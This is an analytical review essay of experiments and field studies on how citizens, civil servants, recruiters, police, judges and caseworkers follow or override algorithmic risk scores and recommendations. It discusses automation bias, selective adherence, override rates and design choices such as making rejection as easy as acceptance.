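The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence. For half the participants, the teacher with the score of 4 had a typical Dutch surname. For the other half, her surname was El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference in how many people followed the score must come from the name or from chance. The comparison included only participants of Dutch descent.

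| Participants | Source of the score | Followed it when the teacher had a Dutch name | Followed it when her name was El Amrani |
|---|---|---|---|
| 792 citizens | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| | Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| | Both combined | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,203 civil servants | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| | Consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| | Both combined | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Among the citizens, a low score harmed El Amrani more. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people follow advice selectively when it matches a stereotype, and that replacing a human adviser with an algorithm doesn't remove this bias.

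The evidence for that is thin. The combined gap of 3.7 percentage points corresponds to about 47 people out of 383 against 35 out of 409. It is statistically significant by the usual standard if one tests only for a gap in the predicted direction (p = 0.042), but not if one tests for a gap in either direction (p = 0.083). The researchers had registered their prediction in advance, which makes the more lenient test legitimate. But when they left out participants who hadn't read the task properly, the gap shrank to 2.5 points and was no longer significant.

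Almost all of the gap also comes from people who believed that consultants had produced the score. The gap was 1 point among those who saw an algorithm's score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge that the experiment was too small to show that the two gaps differ. It is therefore weak evidence of selective adherence to human advice and, taken alone, hardly any evidence of selective adherence to algorithms. The researchers reply that any gap is notable because surveys often miss discrimination that participants hide.

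Other experiments give the idea some support. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with and without a risk score. Participants followed the score more when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

The civil servants, in contrast to the citizens, were more lenient with El Amrani. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the childcare benefits scandal explains this. Dutch tax officials had used a risk algorithm that took account of nationality and wrongly accused families of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, weeks before the survey. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when the researchers asked for an example of public bodies using algorithms. The 498 who knew of no public body using algorithms followed the algorithm's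 advice nearly as often as the consultants' advice (6.9% against 8.8%), a difference that could be chance.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. People who had followed the scandal may have differed from the others in many ways before it happened. The civil servants were older than the citizens (55 on average, against 47) and mostly men. They also answered through a panel with links to the government, so they may have wanted to appear fair. A survey of citizens after the scandal, or of civil servants before it, could have separated the effect of the news from the effect of the job. The researchers also don't know how long any caution lasts.

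### Police officers and their own judgement

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested in *‘Just like I thought’* whether Dutch police officers trust software more when it agrees with their professional judgement. The 124 officers in the study read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and decided where to wait for the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of two locations.

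The researchers interviewed officers beforehand to find out which location most would choose. For the robbery, this was the location near the motorway, since robbers usually escape in fast cars. The system recommended the expected location to some participants and the other location to the rest, with or without a one-sentence explanation.

On average, officers rated their trust in advice that matched the expected judgement at about 5.3 out of 7. They rated advice against it at 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. The researchers estimate that agreement raised trust by 0.38 points, which is unlikely to be chance, and they found no reliable effect of explanations. They conclude that officers follow AI when it confirms what they already thought, rather than trusting it blindly.

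That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data support. Officers still rated their trust in unwelcome advice above the midpoint of the scale. Trust was also only weakly related to whether they followed the advice. Each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of following it by about 1.28, so a 0.38-point increase would raise an even chance to only about 52%. Agreement may also have affected the choice in other ways, but its effect through trust is small.

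The survey originally included a group that got no recommendation, but Selten and colleagues left it out of the analysis because it didn't bear on their hypotheses. That group could have shown how many officers would have chosen each location without advice, and so how much the advice changed their choices. There was also no correct location, since the suspects were imaginary, so we can't tell whether the officers who rejected the unexpected location were showing expertise or stubbornness.

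Still, the result shows a weakness in relying on experienced people as a check. If officers mostly question advice that conflicts with their judgement, they will catch only the errors they would not have made themselves. A home-care official who already favours the company's system has little reason to look further when the tool ranks it first.

### Recruiters, with an unaided group

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, included the comparison that the Dutch experiments lacked. They asked 694 French professionals who screen job applications to read an advertisement for a personnel manager and rate two CVs. One CV fitted the job, and the other was clearly weaker in experience, education, languages and management skills.

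Some participants got no advice. Others got a recommendation from the head of a recruitment agency or from an invented firm's matching software, and in each case it favoured either the stronger or the weaker CV. These are the shares who ranked the weaker CV first:

| Advice | Ranked the weaker CV first |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| Wrong advice from the human expert | 40.0% |
| Wrong advice from the software | 55.4% |

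In this experiment, recruiters made mistakes they would have avoided unaided, and they deferred more to the machine than to a human. Wrong advice from the software raised their error rate by about 20 percentage points, while the 4-point rise after wrong human advice could be due to chance. The recruiters also rated the weaker CV higher on average after the wrong software advice.

They did this even though they said they trusted the human expert more, so a questionnaire about trust would have wrongly predicted whom they would follow. This is a reason for caution about studies that mainly measured trust, such as the one on police officers.

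Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux hesitate to call this automation bias, for two reasons. More than a third of the unaided recruiters also preferred the weaker CV, so many who agreed with the software may have reached that view themselves. Some participants may also have assumed that the software had detected something they had missed. That assumption would be reasonable for a tool of proven quality, but the recruiters knew very little about this one.

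Their figures also allow a rough comparison of the recruiter alone, the software alone and the two together. Unaided recruiters ranked the stronger CV first 64.2% of the time. After wrong advice from the software, 44.6% did. The published totals imply that after right advice the share was about 69%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. If the software is right in a share p of cases, then:

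accuracy with the software = 69% × p + 44.6% × (1 − p)

The software would have to be right about 80% of the time for recruiters using it to match the 64.2% accuracy they reach unaided. At that point, the software choosing alone would do much better than they do. Recruiters using the software do better than the software alone only when it is right less than about 59% of the time. However accurate the software is, recruiters using it never do better than both the software alone and unaided recruiters.

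The calculation rests on one pair of CVs, and recruiters would probably have followed good advice more often if they had known that the software was usually right. But it shows how a human check can fail to add anything, because the recruiters ignored much of the good advice and accepted too much of the bad.

### Cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin used a task with a checkable answer. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using three features of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Some participants read that the adviser had been tested extensively, and others that it was still being tested.

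This design records each person's answer before the advice arrives, so it doesn't need a separate unaided group to measure the effect of wrong advice. If someone then changes a right answer to a wrong one, the advice is the likely cause.

In 2025, the researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education. In the easier rounds with wrong AI advice, the public changed to the wrong answer 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjustment for age, sex, AI knowledge and other differences.

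Neither group showed clear signs of deferring more to machines than to people. Across all rounds, cadets changed their answer 6.5% of the time after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice. Members of the public did so 12.1% and 11.1% of the time. Cadets did respond to how well tested the adviser was, changing their answer 8.5% of the time for a tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing. The public made almost no distinction between the two.

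Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets better judges of when to rely on a machine, though they say they can't prove it. Their analysis gives this only limited support, because a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for which group they were in.

The cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public and about 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has no reason to stick to a first answer, so changing it on advice is sensible even if the advice later proves wrong. The researchers adjusted for practice results, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots spread during that time, which makes the comparison harder still.

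Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. Their analysis seems to mistakenly include all the easier rounds with AI advice, rather than only those where the advice contradicted the person's first answer. The 702 members of the public played five easier rounds each, or 3,510 in total, and got AI advice in about 45% of them. That is roughly 1,580 rounds, close to the 1,592 in the analysis.

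If so, anyone who was right from the start, got advice that agreed and kept their answer counts as having rejected good advice. The 45% is then a poor measure of aversion. The figures for wrong advice have a milder version of this problem, because they seem to include people whose first answer was already wrong and matched the advice. These people had no right answer to abandon, so the shares who gave way when the machine contradicted a right answer were probably higher than 18.2% and 8.3%.

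### Advice that comes with an argument

The advisers in these experiments mostly gave a score, a ranking or a label. A language model can also give reasons in prose, answer objections and revise its recommendation. The official who asks a chatbot why the company's system came first will get a fluent answer whether or not the ranking is sound. Experiments on how recruiters respond to a matching score are therefore weak evidence of how she will respond to the chatbot's explanation.

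The randomised experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite comes closer, since it tested how people respond to wrong AI suggestions. It shows what makes people less likely to correct those errors, but not whether they would trust the same suggestion more from an algorithm than from a colleague.

To test how a chatbot affects officials' decisions, researchers would need to record each official's view first, then randomly assign them sound or flawed advice. They would also need to give another group the same text under a colleague's name, since a well-written argument might persuade officials whoever appeared to have written it.

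### Why the results conflict

Some of the results seem to conflict only because the studies asked different questions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no extra deference to algorithms among citizens, while Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that an aid caused mistakes, and both can be true. But the share of people who follow wrong or contradicted advice from a machine also ranges from about 5% to about 65%.

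| Participants | Where the contrary evidence was | Followed the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Students in a flight simulator | On gauges that they had to check during another task | About 65% |
| French recruiters | In two CVs that they had to compare | 55.4% |
| Young members of the public | In a picture, with seconds to decide | 18.2% |
| West Point cadets | In a picture, with seconds to decide | 8.3% |
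| Dutch citizens | In words, beside the score | 11.1% |
| Dutch civil servants | In words, beside the score | 4.8% |

The numbers measure slightly different things. The recruiters' figure, for example, includes people who would have chosen the weaker CV anyway. Still, people followed the machine least when the contrary evidence was already written out next to the advice, or when they could check the answer well themselves. They followed it most when they had to find or work out the evidence. This pattern is only suggestive, because no experiment here varied only the position of the evidence.

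For the ministry, this suggests that the bottom of a paper file is the worst place for the auditor's letter, because there it is more like a gauge that nobody has time to read. A column headed "problems at other clients", with a short sentence about the lost logs, would put the official in a position like that of the Dutch school boards.

Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from following bad advice. The cadets did better than the public, but more experienced recruiters were, if anything, slightly more likely to follow the software when it was wrong. The police officers' experience led them to form their own views, which helps against bad advice only when those views are right. Skill at the particular task probably matters more than seniority, and an official who has worked on benefits for 20 years may never have compared software contracts.

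The stakes in these studies were low. No teacher lost her job, and the cadets earned a little course credit for finishing the survey, whatever their answers. An official who has to defend a real decision might check more carefully, or might follow the tool to have a justification if the decision goes wrong. Financial rewards alone may not change much. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc mention an experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) in which people predicting reoffending barely changed their predictions in response to an algorithm, even when the researchers paid them for correct ones.

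Participants also encountered the software only once, or for a few minutes. According to Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera (2016) reviewed experiments and found that people made more automation-bias errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An office that has used a good tool for two years may be more vulnerable than any group in a one-off survey. If so, the low figures from the Netherlands were measured when officials were most alert.

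### Nobody seems to have tested a ranking of policies

In each of these experiments, people made decisions about a single case, such as a teacher, a job applicant, a suspect or an aircraft. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether officials defer to a ranked comparison of policy options, so any claim about how the home-care official will treat her table is an inference from other tasks.

The school board experiment is the closest match to a real comparison tool. Participants saw a table with options in rows and criteria in columns, and one column contradicted another. But the table had no weights or total, and it showed all the evidence at once. In a real tool, the total hides some disagreements between columns, and the table leaves out some facts.

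To run the test, researchers would first have to define a wrong ranking, since officials can reasonably disagree about weights. One solution is to plant a false figure so that the top-ranked option is actually worse than another on every criterion, and no set of weights can justify choosing it. One group of officials would get only the file, a second would get the file and a ranking attributed to software, and a third would get the file and the same ranking attributed to consultants. All three groups could find the correct figure in the file.

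About 100 officials in each group would usually be enough to detect an effect as large as the rise from 35.8% to 55.4% among French recruiters. Detecting a small difference between software and consultants would take thousands.

Researchers would need a different experiment to test whether officials defer to a tool's default weights. They could ask officials for their own weights, show them the defaults, and then let them revise. If an official first gives cost 50% of the weight, sees a default of 30%, and settles on 35%, she has moved 15 of the 20 points towards the default, a weight of advice of 0.75. If officials moved that far towards defaults that the researchers had picked at random, the tool would be setting the ministry's priorities, even if every figure in the table were correct.

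## What do officials do with scores in real offices?

Experimenters know which advice is wrong because they put the errors there, but an office doesn't know, so the easiest figure for it to report is how often its officials agreed with the tool. Two offices with the same agreement rate can have very different results.

### Two offices with the same agreement rate

Suppose a tool answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant qualifies for an allowance, and gets 900 right. In each of two offices, officials override 50 of its answers.

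| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides that correct a mistake by the tool | 40 | 5 |
| Overrides that spoil a right answer | 10 | 45 |
| Errors that remain (the tool alone makes 100) | 70 | 140 |
| Agreement with the tool | 95% | 95% |

Officials in Office A mostly override the tool when it is wrong, and errors drop from 100 to 70. In Office B, officials override it at random, so only one in ten overrides is of a mistake, and errors rise to 140.

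The 50 overrides leave accuracy unchanged if 25 of them fall on the tool's mistakes. An official who contradicts a tool that is right nine times in ten therefore has to be right at least half the time, which usually requires information about the file that the tool lacks. If the tool assigns a risk level from one to four, more than half of her overrides have to fall on mistakes, because she can replace one wrong level with another.

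The same caution applies to VioGén, the system Spanish police use to rate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. Critics point out that officers seldom change its ratings, but a low rate of changes would be consistent with either office in the table.

### What caseworkers say when they see a score

Few researchers have heard officials discuss a score while deciding a case. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The transcripts cover 207 reports, randomly assigned to teams that could see a risk score or teams that couldn't.

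The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The tool calculates it from 460 items in old records, not from the new report. Teams read the family's history and the new report, discussed them, and only then opened the score and made a final decision.

When the score matched their view, the teams accepted it and moved on, and the researchers never heard anyone question it. This fits what Dutch police officers reported in the survey on suspects' escape routes.

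Caseworkers found scores in the middle of the scale useless. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed the chance that a child with each score would be removed from home, which was less than 5% for a score below 9 and 35% for a score of 20, the highest possible. The teams could have agreed on a percentage above which they would investigate, but they discussed only the score. So they may not have noticed that about two in three children with a score of 20 would stay at home.

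The longest discussions came when the score differed from the team's judgment, and the caseworkers usually explained the difference away. Some of their reasons were sound. One pointed out that the score couldn't reflect a child's injury, because the injury appeared only in the new report. Other reasons were based on misunderstandings of the tool. It didn't use parents' criminal records, but caseworkers expected high scores for families where a parent had one, and one guessed that a score was low because the only item in the history was a drink-driving charge. Staff had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they hadn't read the materials.

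Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In both, the team had planned to take no action but decided that someone should look further after seeing a high score (16 and 20). In the first case, the team already had doubts about a child's cuts, and the score gave one member a reason to press the point.

The researchers also found no statistical relationship between scores and decisions, and took this as confirmation that the scores rarely made anyone reconsider. But the sample is too small to establish that. Their estimate is compatible with the odds of an investigation being anywhere from 0.4 to 1.8 times as high when the score is ten points higher. If there really was no relationship, that would be troubling, because scores and decisions that both reflect danger should often agree, even when made independently.

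The caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them, and the county had only recently introduced the tool. In one discussion, a team worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision "because of the score". Supervisors had a more formal role in Pennsylvania.

### A hotline with the wrong numbers on the screen

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-abuse hotline workers a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. The tool flags a report if the predicted risk of a child's removal from home reaches 18. A worker then needs a supervisor's approval to drop the report, but no approval to investigate it.

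The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros in place of some families' real figures. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 10,946 reports and compared them with what workers had seen. The score on screen was too low for 53% of the reports and too high for 24%, though often by only a little. The effect on flags was larger:

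| | Workers saw a flag | Workers saw no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated score called for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Recalculated score called for no flag | 41 | 8,056 |

More than two thirds of the flags that should have appeared were missing. Some mismatches were not software faults, because facts about a family, such as who the alleged abuser was, could change between the call and the recalculation.

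Workers did not simply follow the wrong scores. When a report should have had a flag, they investigated it about as often whether or not the flag appeared. An earlier version of the study, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), compares reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15. Workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Among the families investigated, more than half of those whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

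The workers could notice the problem because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still showed the correct history. Many had also made these decisions for years without a tool. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that this experience may have helped, but *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of child-abuse hotline screening, found no evidence that more experienced workers were better at compensating for errors in the score. It did find that senior workers investigated far more reports at any given score.

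The fault didn't affect families at random, which limits what the comparison can show. Families whose scores were too low may have been in more danger for reasons that workers could hear on the phone. In that case, workers would have investigated them more often even if the low scores had some influence. Fogliato and colleagues accept this and claim only that workers did not follow the score indiscriminately.

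The supervisor's approval may have had more effect than the number. In the 41 cases with a mistaken flag, workers were more likely to investigate than in similar cases without one, and the investigations were less likely to lead to services, as we would expect if workers were making commission errors. Fogliato and colleagues call this only a hint, because the sample was small and they had set a strict 1% significance threshold. The increase in investigations had a p-value of 0.02, which would pass the more common 5% test.

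The 2020 version seems to point the other way, since workers investigated 57% of the reports with a mistaken flag and 66% of flagged reports overall. Both results can be true, because workers may have sensed that some flags were wrong and still investigated more of those families than they would have without a flag. If workers need permission not to investigate a flagged report, they may investigate it even when they don't believe the score.

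Workers also kept the tool from widening the racial gap in investigations. After the tool arrived, they investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports, the same nine-point gap as before. If the tool alone had chosen the same number of reports to investigate, the gap would have been 15 points.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Fogliato and colleagues could check whether an investigation had been worthwhile only for families that the county investigated. If a worker wrongly dropped a report, the mistake appears in the records only if someone calls again or officials notice that the child has been harmed. Economists call this the selective labels problem, and it affects almost every study of officials' overrides.

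Suppose a tool recommends releasing 90 of 100 defendants before trial, and the judge detains eight of those 90. The court's records look the same whether all eight would have committed a crime or none would have, so they can't show whether she prevented eight crimes or jailed eight people for nothing. If she instead frees someone the tool rated as dangerous, people can see what that person does next, so the records contain her mistaken releases but not her mistaken detentions.

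We can't assume that the detained defendants would have behaved like the released ones, because the judge chose whom to release. If she judged risk well, the people she detained were riskier.

The decision can also change the outcome. If Spanish police protect a woman because her risk rating is high, and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

One way to estimate what would happen if a court followed the tool is to use differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a court assigns judges in rotation, so that each gets a similar mix of defendants. Among defendants whom the tool scores below some level of risk, one judge releases 70%, another 80% and a third 90%, and the shares of those released who miss court or commit a crime are 10%, 12% and 14% respectively. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone in the group gives 16%, the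 estimated rate if the court followed the tool and released them all. Researchers can then compare this estimate with the record of a judge who, using her own judgment, releases the same share of all defendants as the tool would.

The estimate is accurate only if the line also fits the last 10% of defendants. If they are much more dangerous than the rest, the true figure could be well above 16%. The method also needs judges who release nearly everyone in the group, and it assumes that a judge affects what defendants do only by releasing or detaining them.

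### Judges who overrule the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed this approach to study bail decisions. Their data come from one US city between October 2016 and March 2020, according to the NBER research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. An algorithm there gave judges a score for the risk of misconduct before trial and a recommendation on release.

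Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. These judges resemble Office B. The study also reports that the other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, which an average over all the judges would have hidden.

Accuracy here means predicting misconduct correctly, and judges may have had other aims. A judge might release a mother whom the tool rates as risky because her children have nobody else to look after them. The data would count this as a poor override, although the judge might defend it in court. But even if most judges had such reasons, it would still be unclear why a tenth of them predicted misconduct more accurately than the algorithm.

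A recommendation can also affect decisions separately from the information in the score. Until June 2011, Kentucky judges saw risk scores without recommendations. After that, they also received recommendations, but only for cases below a cut-off, according to *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a summary of the research in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used this difference to separate the two effects. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

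Judges could already see how risky these defendants were, so better information is unlikely to explain the change. Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for a mistake. If a released defendant attacks someone, the judge can point out that the official tool had advised release. This differs from the usual accounts of automation bias, since a judge who follows a recommendation to avoid blame may have read the whole file and may not trust the tool at all.

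The policy's effects differed by race. In an earlier draft, Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because judges differed in how closely they followed the advice. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that Kentucky's tool did not increase releases overall, because judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. This is consistent with Albright's 30% to 40%, which applies to the type of bail in cases near the cut-off, not to the total number of people released.

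Supporters of pretrial scores hoped for large and lasting reductions in the number of people in jail. Fogliato and colleagues reviewed studies of the tools in use and write that such reductions have rarely happened, and that researchers mostly blame judges' very uneven compliance. They also describe a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) of sentencing in Maryland, where people working without software had made arithmetical mistakes in the recommended sentences. Judges gave more lenient sentences for violent offences when the recommendation was too low, but tended to discount it when it was too high.

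Evidence on reoffending is harder to interpret. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied parole officers who could move a person to a higher or lower level of supervision than the score recommended. When officers raised the level, fewer people reoffended. The officers may have spotted dangers that the score missed, but closer supervision might have reduced reoffending for almost anybody. We could credit the officers' judgement only if we knew that the people they chose benefited more from closer supervision than others with the same score would have.

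### Swedish caseworkers and jobseekers

*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025), a working paper on the Swedish Public Employment Service, centres on the difference between who is at risk and who would benefit. It examines 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made about unemployed people in 2022. The Service's tool predicts how likely a person is to find work within six months, then recommends that the person search alone or join a programme, such as job-search coaching or training. Caseworkers see the recommendation but not the score. Jobseekers book a time without knowing whom they will meet, so each caseworker gets a similar mix of people.

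| The tool recommended | Decisions | Caseworkers did something else |
|---|---|---|
| Searching alone | 118,618 | 9.3% |
| A programme | 12,087 | 53.7% |

The average caseworker departed from the recommendation in only 13.5% of cases, but caseworkers rejected more than half of the recommendations to put someone in a programme. Some of these may not have been real rejections, because Rambjer had to infer many decisions from what happened next. A person who didn't start a programme within three months was generally counted as searching alone, so a delay caused by a waiting list could be counted as a rejection.

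Caseworkers had to record a reason when they departed from a recommendation for coaching. The most common reason for letting the person search alone was that they already had some work or would soon start a job. A tool can miss recent changes like these, which a caseworker can learn about by talking to the person. A few caseworkers wrote that the person was likely to find work without help, and Rambjer reports that this group found jobs more often than randomly chosen jobseekers would have, by 6.8 percentage points. That would put their rate at about 62%. But elsewhere the paper gives rates for such cases of 35% for one set of caseworkers and 56% for the other. The combined rate can't be higher than 56%, so the figure needs checking.

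Overall, departures from the tool did not help clients find work. Rambjer compared jobseekers who happened to meet caseworkers with high and low rates of departure. At the average rate, full-time employment within six months was 1.4 percentage points lower than it would have been if caseworkers had followed the tool every time. Earnings were about 3% lower. After 12 months the employment effect was smaller and could have been chance, but Rambjer had 12-month data for fewer than half of the cases.

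Six months is a short time to judge these decisions. People in a programme have less time to look for work, and caseworkers put more people in programmes than the tool recommended. Rambjer finds that this explains little of the effect, which came mostly from which people the caseworkers chose. But a year of data is still too little to tell whether a training course helps people in the third year.

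The tool may also measure the wrong thing. Suppose Anna has a 20% chance of finding a job on her own and 25% with a programme, while Bo has a 50% chance on his own and 70% with one. The tool would give the programme to Anna because she is more likely to stay unemployed, but Bo would gain four times as much from it. Caseworkers who chose people like Bo would look like poor predictors of unemployment, yet would get more people into work.

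Rambjer tested whether caseworkers were making this trade and found that, on average, they did worse on both counts. The people they left to search alone found work 1.3 percentage points less often than the people the tool would have left to search alone. Only 20% of caseworkers beat the tool on this measure, although 71% beat a random choice. Caseworkers also gave more programmes to people born in Sweden, whom the tool had recommended for fewer programmes than their job prospects justified. Employment fell among the Swedish-born and didn't change among immigrants.

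Managers at the Service also made the tool worse by applying cut-offs based on how long a person had been unemployed, which changed the order in which people qualified for help. Using the original scores to choose who would search alone would have beaten a random choice by 2.8 percentage points, but the cut-offs reduced this advantage to 1.8. This loss was nearly as large as the loss from caseworkers departing from the tool's recommendations, and counting overrides would not reveal it.

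### Showing the score to some teams and not others

Deciding at random which cases come with a score is a cleaner way to learn whether the score helps. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, did this with 4,752 reports about children in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and offered more services to their families, while little changed for lower-risk children. There were fewer new reports of maltreatment afterwards, and the researchers found no sign that racial gaps had widened.

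This is better evidence than any comparison of agreement rates, because the two groups of families differed only by chance. It measures the combined effect of the supervisors and the score without requiring a guess about what would have happened to each child under another decision. However, some of the drop in new reports could come from the placements themselves, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the people a teacher or neighbour might have reported. The number of reports also doesn't show whether a placement was good for the child.

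Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a similar trial with 4,681 families, in which teams deciding on investigations could consult a score for a random set of the families. Most children in California with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated, so Grimon and Mills tested whether a score could direct investigations to the right families. Rambjer cites the trial as a case where people and an algorithm did better together.

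Trials have also found no effect. Rambjer describes one by Behncke and colleagues (2006), who gave some caseworkers a tool for choosing employment programmes. Those caseworkers mostly didn't follow it, and their clients were no more likely to find work than other caseworkers' clients.

Across larger areas the effects look small. Using data from 121 US counties, Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, found that adopting a risk tool reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1%. The decline was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children. It could mean that fewer children came to harm or that investigators confirmed fewer of the cases in front of them, and the number of confirmations alone can't distinguish between the two.

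None of these trials can show how officials respond to a wrong score, because no ethics board would let researchers give hotline workers false numbers about real children. Research on that question depends on accidents like the one in Allegheny County.

### Caseloads, bosses and habits

In a survey experiment, a participant can follow or reject each recommendation without affecting the next one, but an office has limited staff. After the tool arrived in Allegheny County, workers investigated 77% of the reports that the model placed in its highest-risk group, up from 65%. For all other reports, the rate fell from 61% to 49%. The total barely changed because the county's capacity was limited, so each extra visit to a high-scoring family meant one fewer elsewhere. If the tool underrated a family outside the highest-risk group, that family's chance of a visit may have dropped even though no worker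 decided to trust the score.

Caseload also limits how much officials can check. The Colorado teams spent about 12 minutes on an average report, and sometimes only one minute. That time included reading the family's history, where a caseworker might find a fact that contradicts the score. It is unclear whether a busier office would check less, because none of these studies varied the workload.

Managers can make agreement easier than disagreement. The Pennsylvania rule required a supervisor's signature to override the tool. In Sweden, caseworkers needed a committee's approval to give coaching that the tool had not recommended, and the Service strongly advised them not to refuse coaching that the tool recommended. The Kentucky judges had no such rule, but a recommendation still offered them protection if a decision went wrong. Experiments lack these pressures when no manager will read the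 answers. The pressures can also make officials defer to a tool whether or not they believe it, so training them to be sceptical would not remove that deference.

Habit is the least understood of these influences. The Colorado teams had a settled procedure for reaching agreement before the tool existed, and the score came at the end of it. Eiermann and colleagues think this may have protected the teams' judgement. The habit could fade as staff leave, because new recruits learn the procedure with the score already in it. In laboratory studies, people become less careful with automation that is nearly always right. This remains untested in these offices, because most of the records above come from a tool's first few years and don't follow the same officials long enough to show whether they check the scores less as they get used to the tool.

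These studies all concern decisions about individual people or families, so applying them to the home-care ministry's choice is an inference. But pressure from managers would probably affect that choice too. If the official needs her director's approval to propose anything except the top-ranked system, she has a reason to propose that system however good or bad the ranking is.

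## Which design choices keep officials' own judgement at work?

When a rule lets only the top-ranked system go forward without the director's approval, choosing that system is easier than choosing any other. Designers can remove that imbalance, and they can also change when officials see a recommendation, what comes with it, and how often somebody checks the result. Researchers have tested several of these changes, but mostly on students and crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. It is therefore usually an inference that the results apply to officials, and always an inference that they apply to a choice between policies.

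### Making it as easy to reject as to accept

The UK Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend immigration decisions and enforcement action. Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year on freedom of information requests to learn how it works. According to its report *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but can accept one without explanation. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that officials with a backlog and targets have every reason to accept.

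In a decision notice, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, quotes the Home Office as telling it that staff accept or reject each recommendation and that the department sets no targets for either. Privacy International has published a statement from an organisation whose clients are affected by the tool, saying that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. Both accounts can be true, since an office can make accepting less work without setting a target for it. Neither includes figures on how often officials accept a wrong recommendation, so the documents show that accepting takes less work than rejecting, but not what effect this has.

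The best test of unequal effort is the experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues cite. In *Bias in the Loop: How Humans Evaluate AI-Generated Suggestions*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and made four of the last seven wrong. Half the participants could reject a figure with one click, while the other half also had to enter the correct one.

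Participants who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. They were right slightly more often overall (68% against 66%), but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics. The extra work therefore discouraged rejections but had almost no net effect on accuracy.

This weakens the simple argument against the Home Office's rule. If a tool is nearly always right, making officials explain their rejections could reduce total errors by stopping careless rejections. But the remaining errors would tend to be wrongly accepted recommendations. IPIC's recommendations cover deportations, and wrongly accepting one of those does more harm than wrongly rejecting one that an official can reconsider next month.

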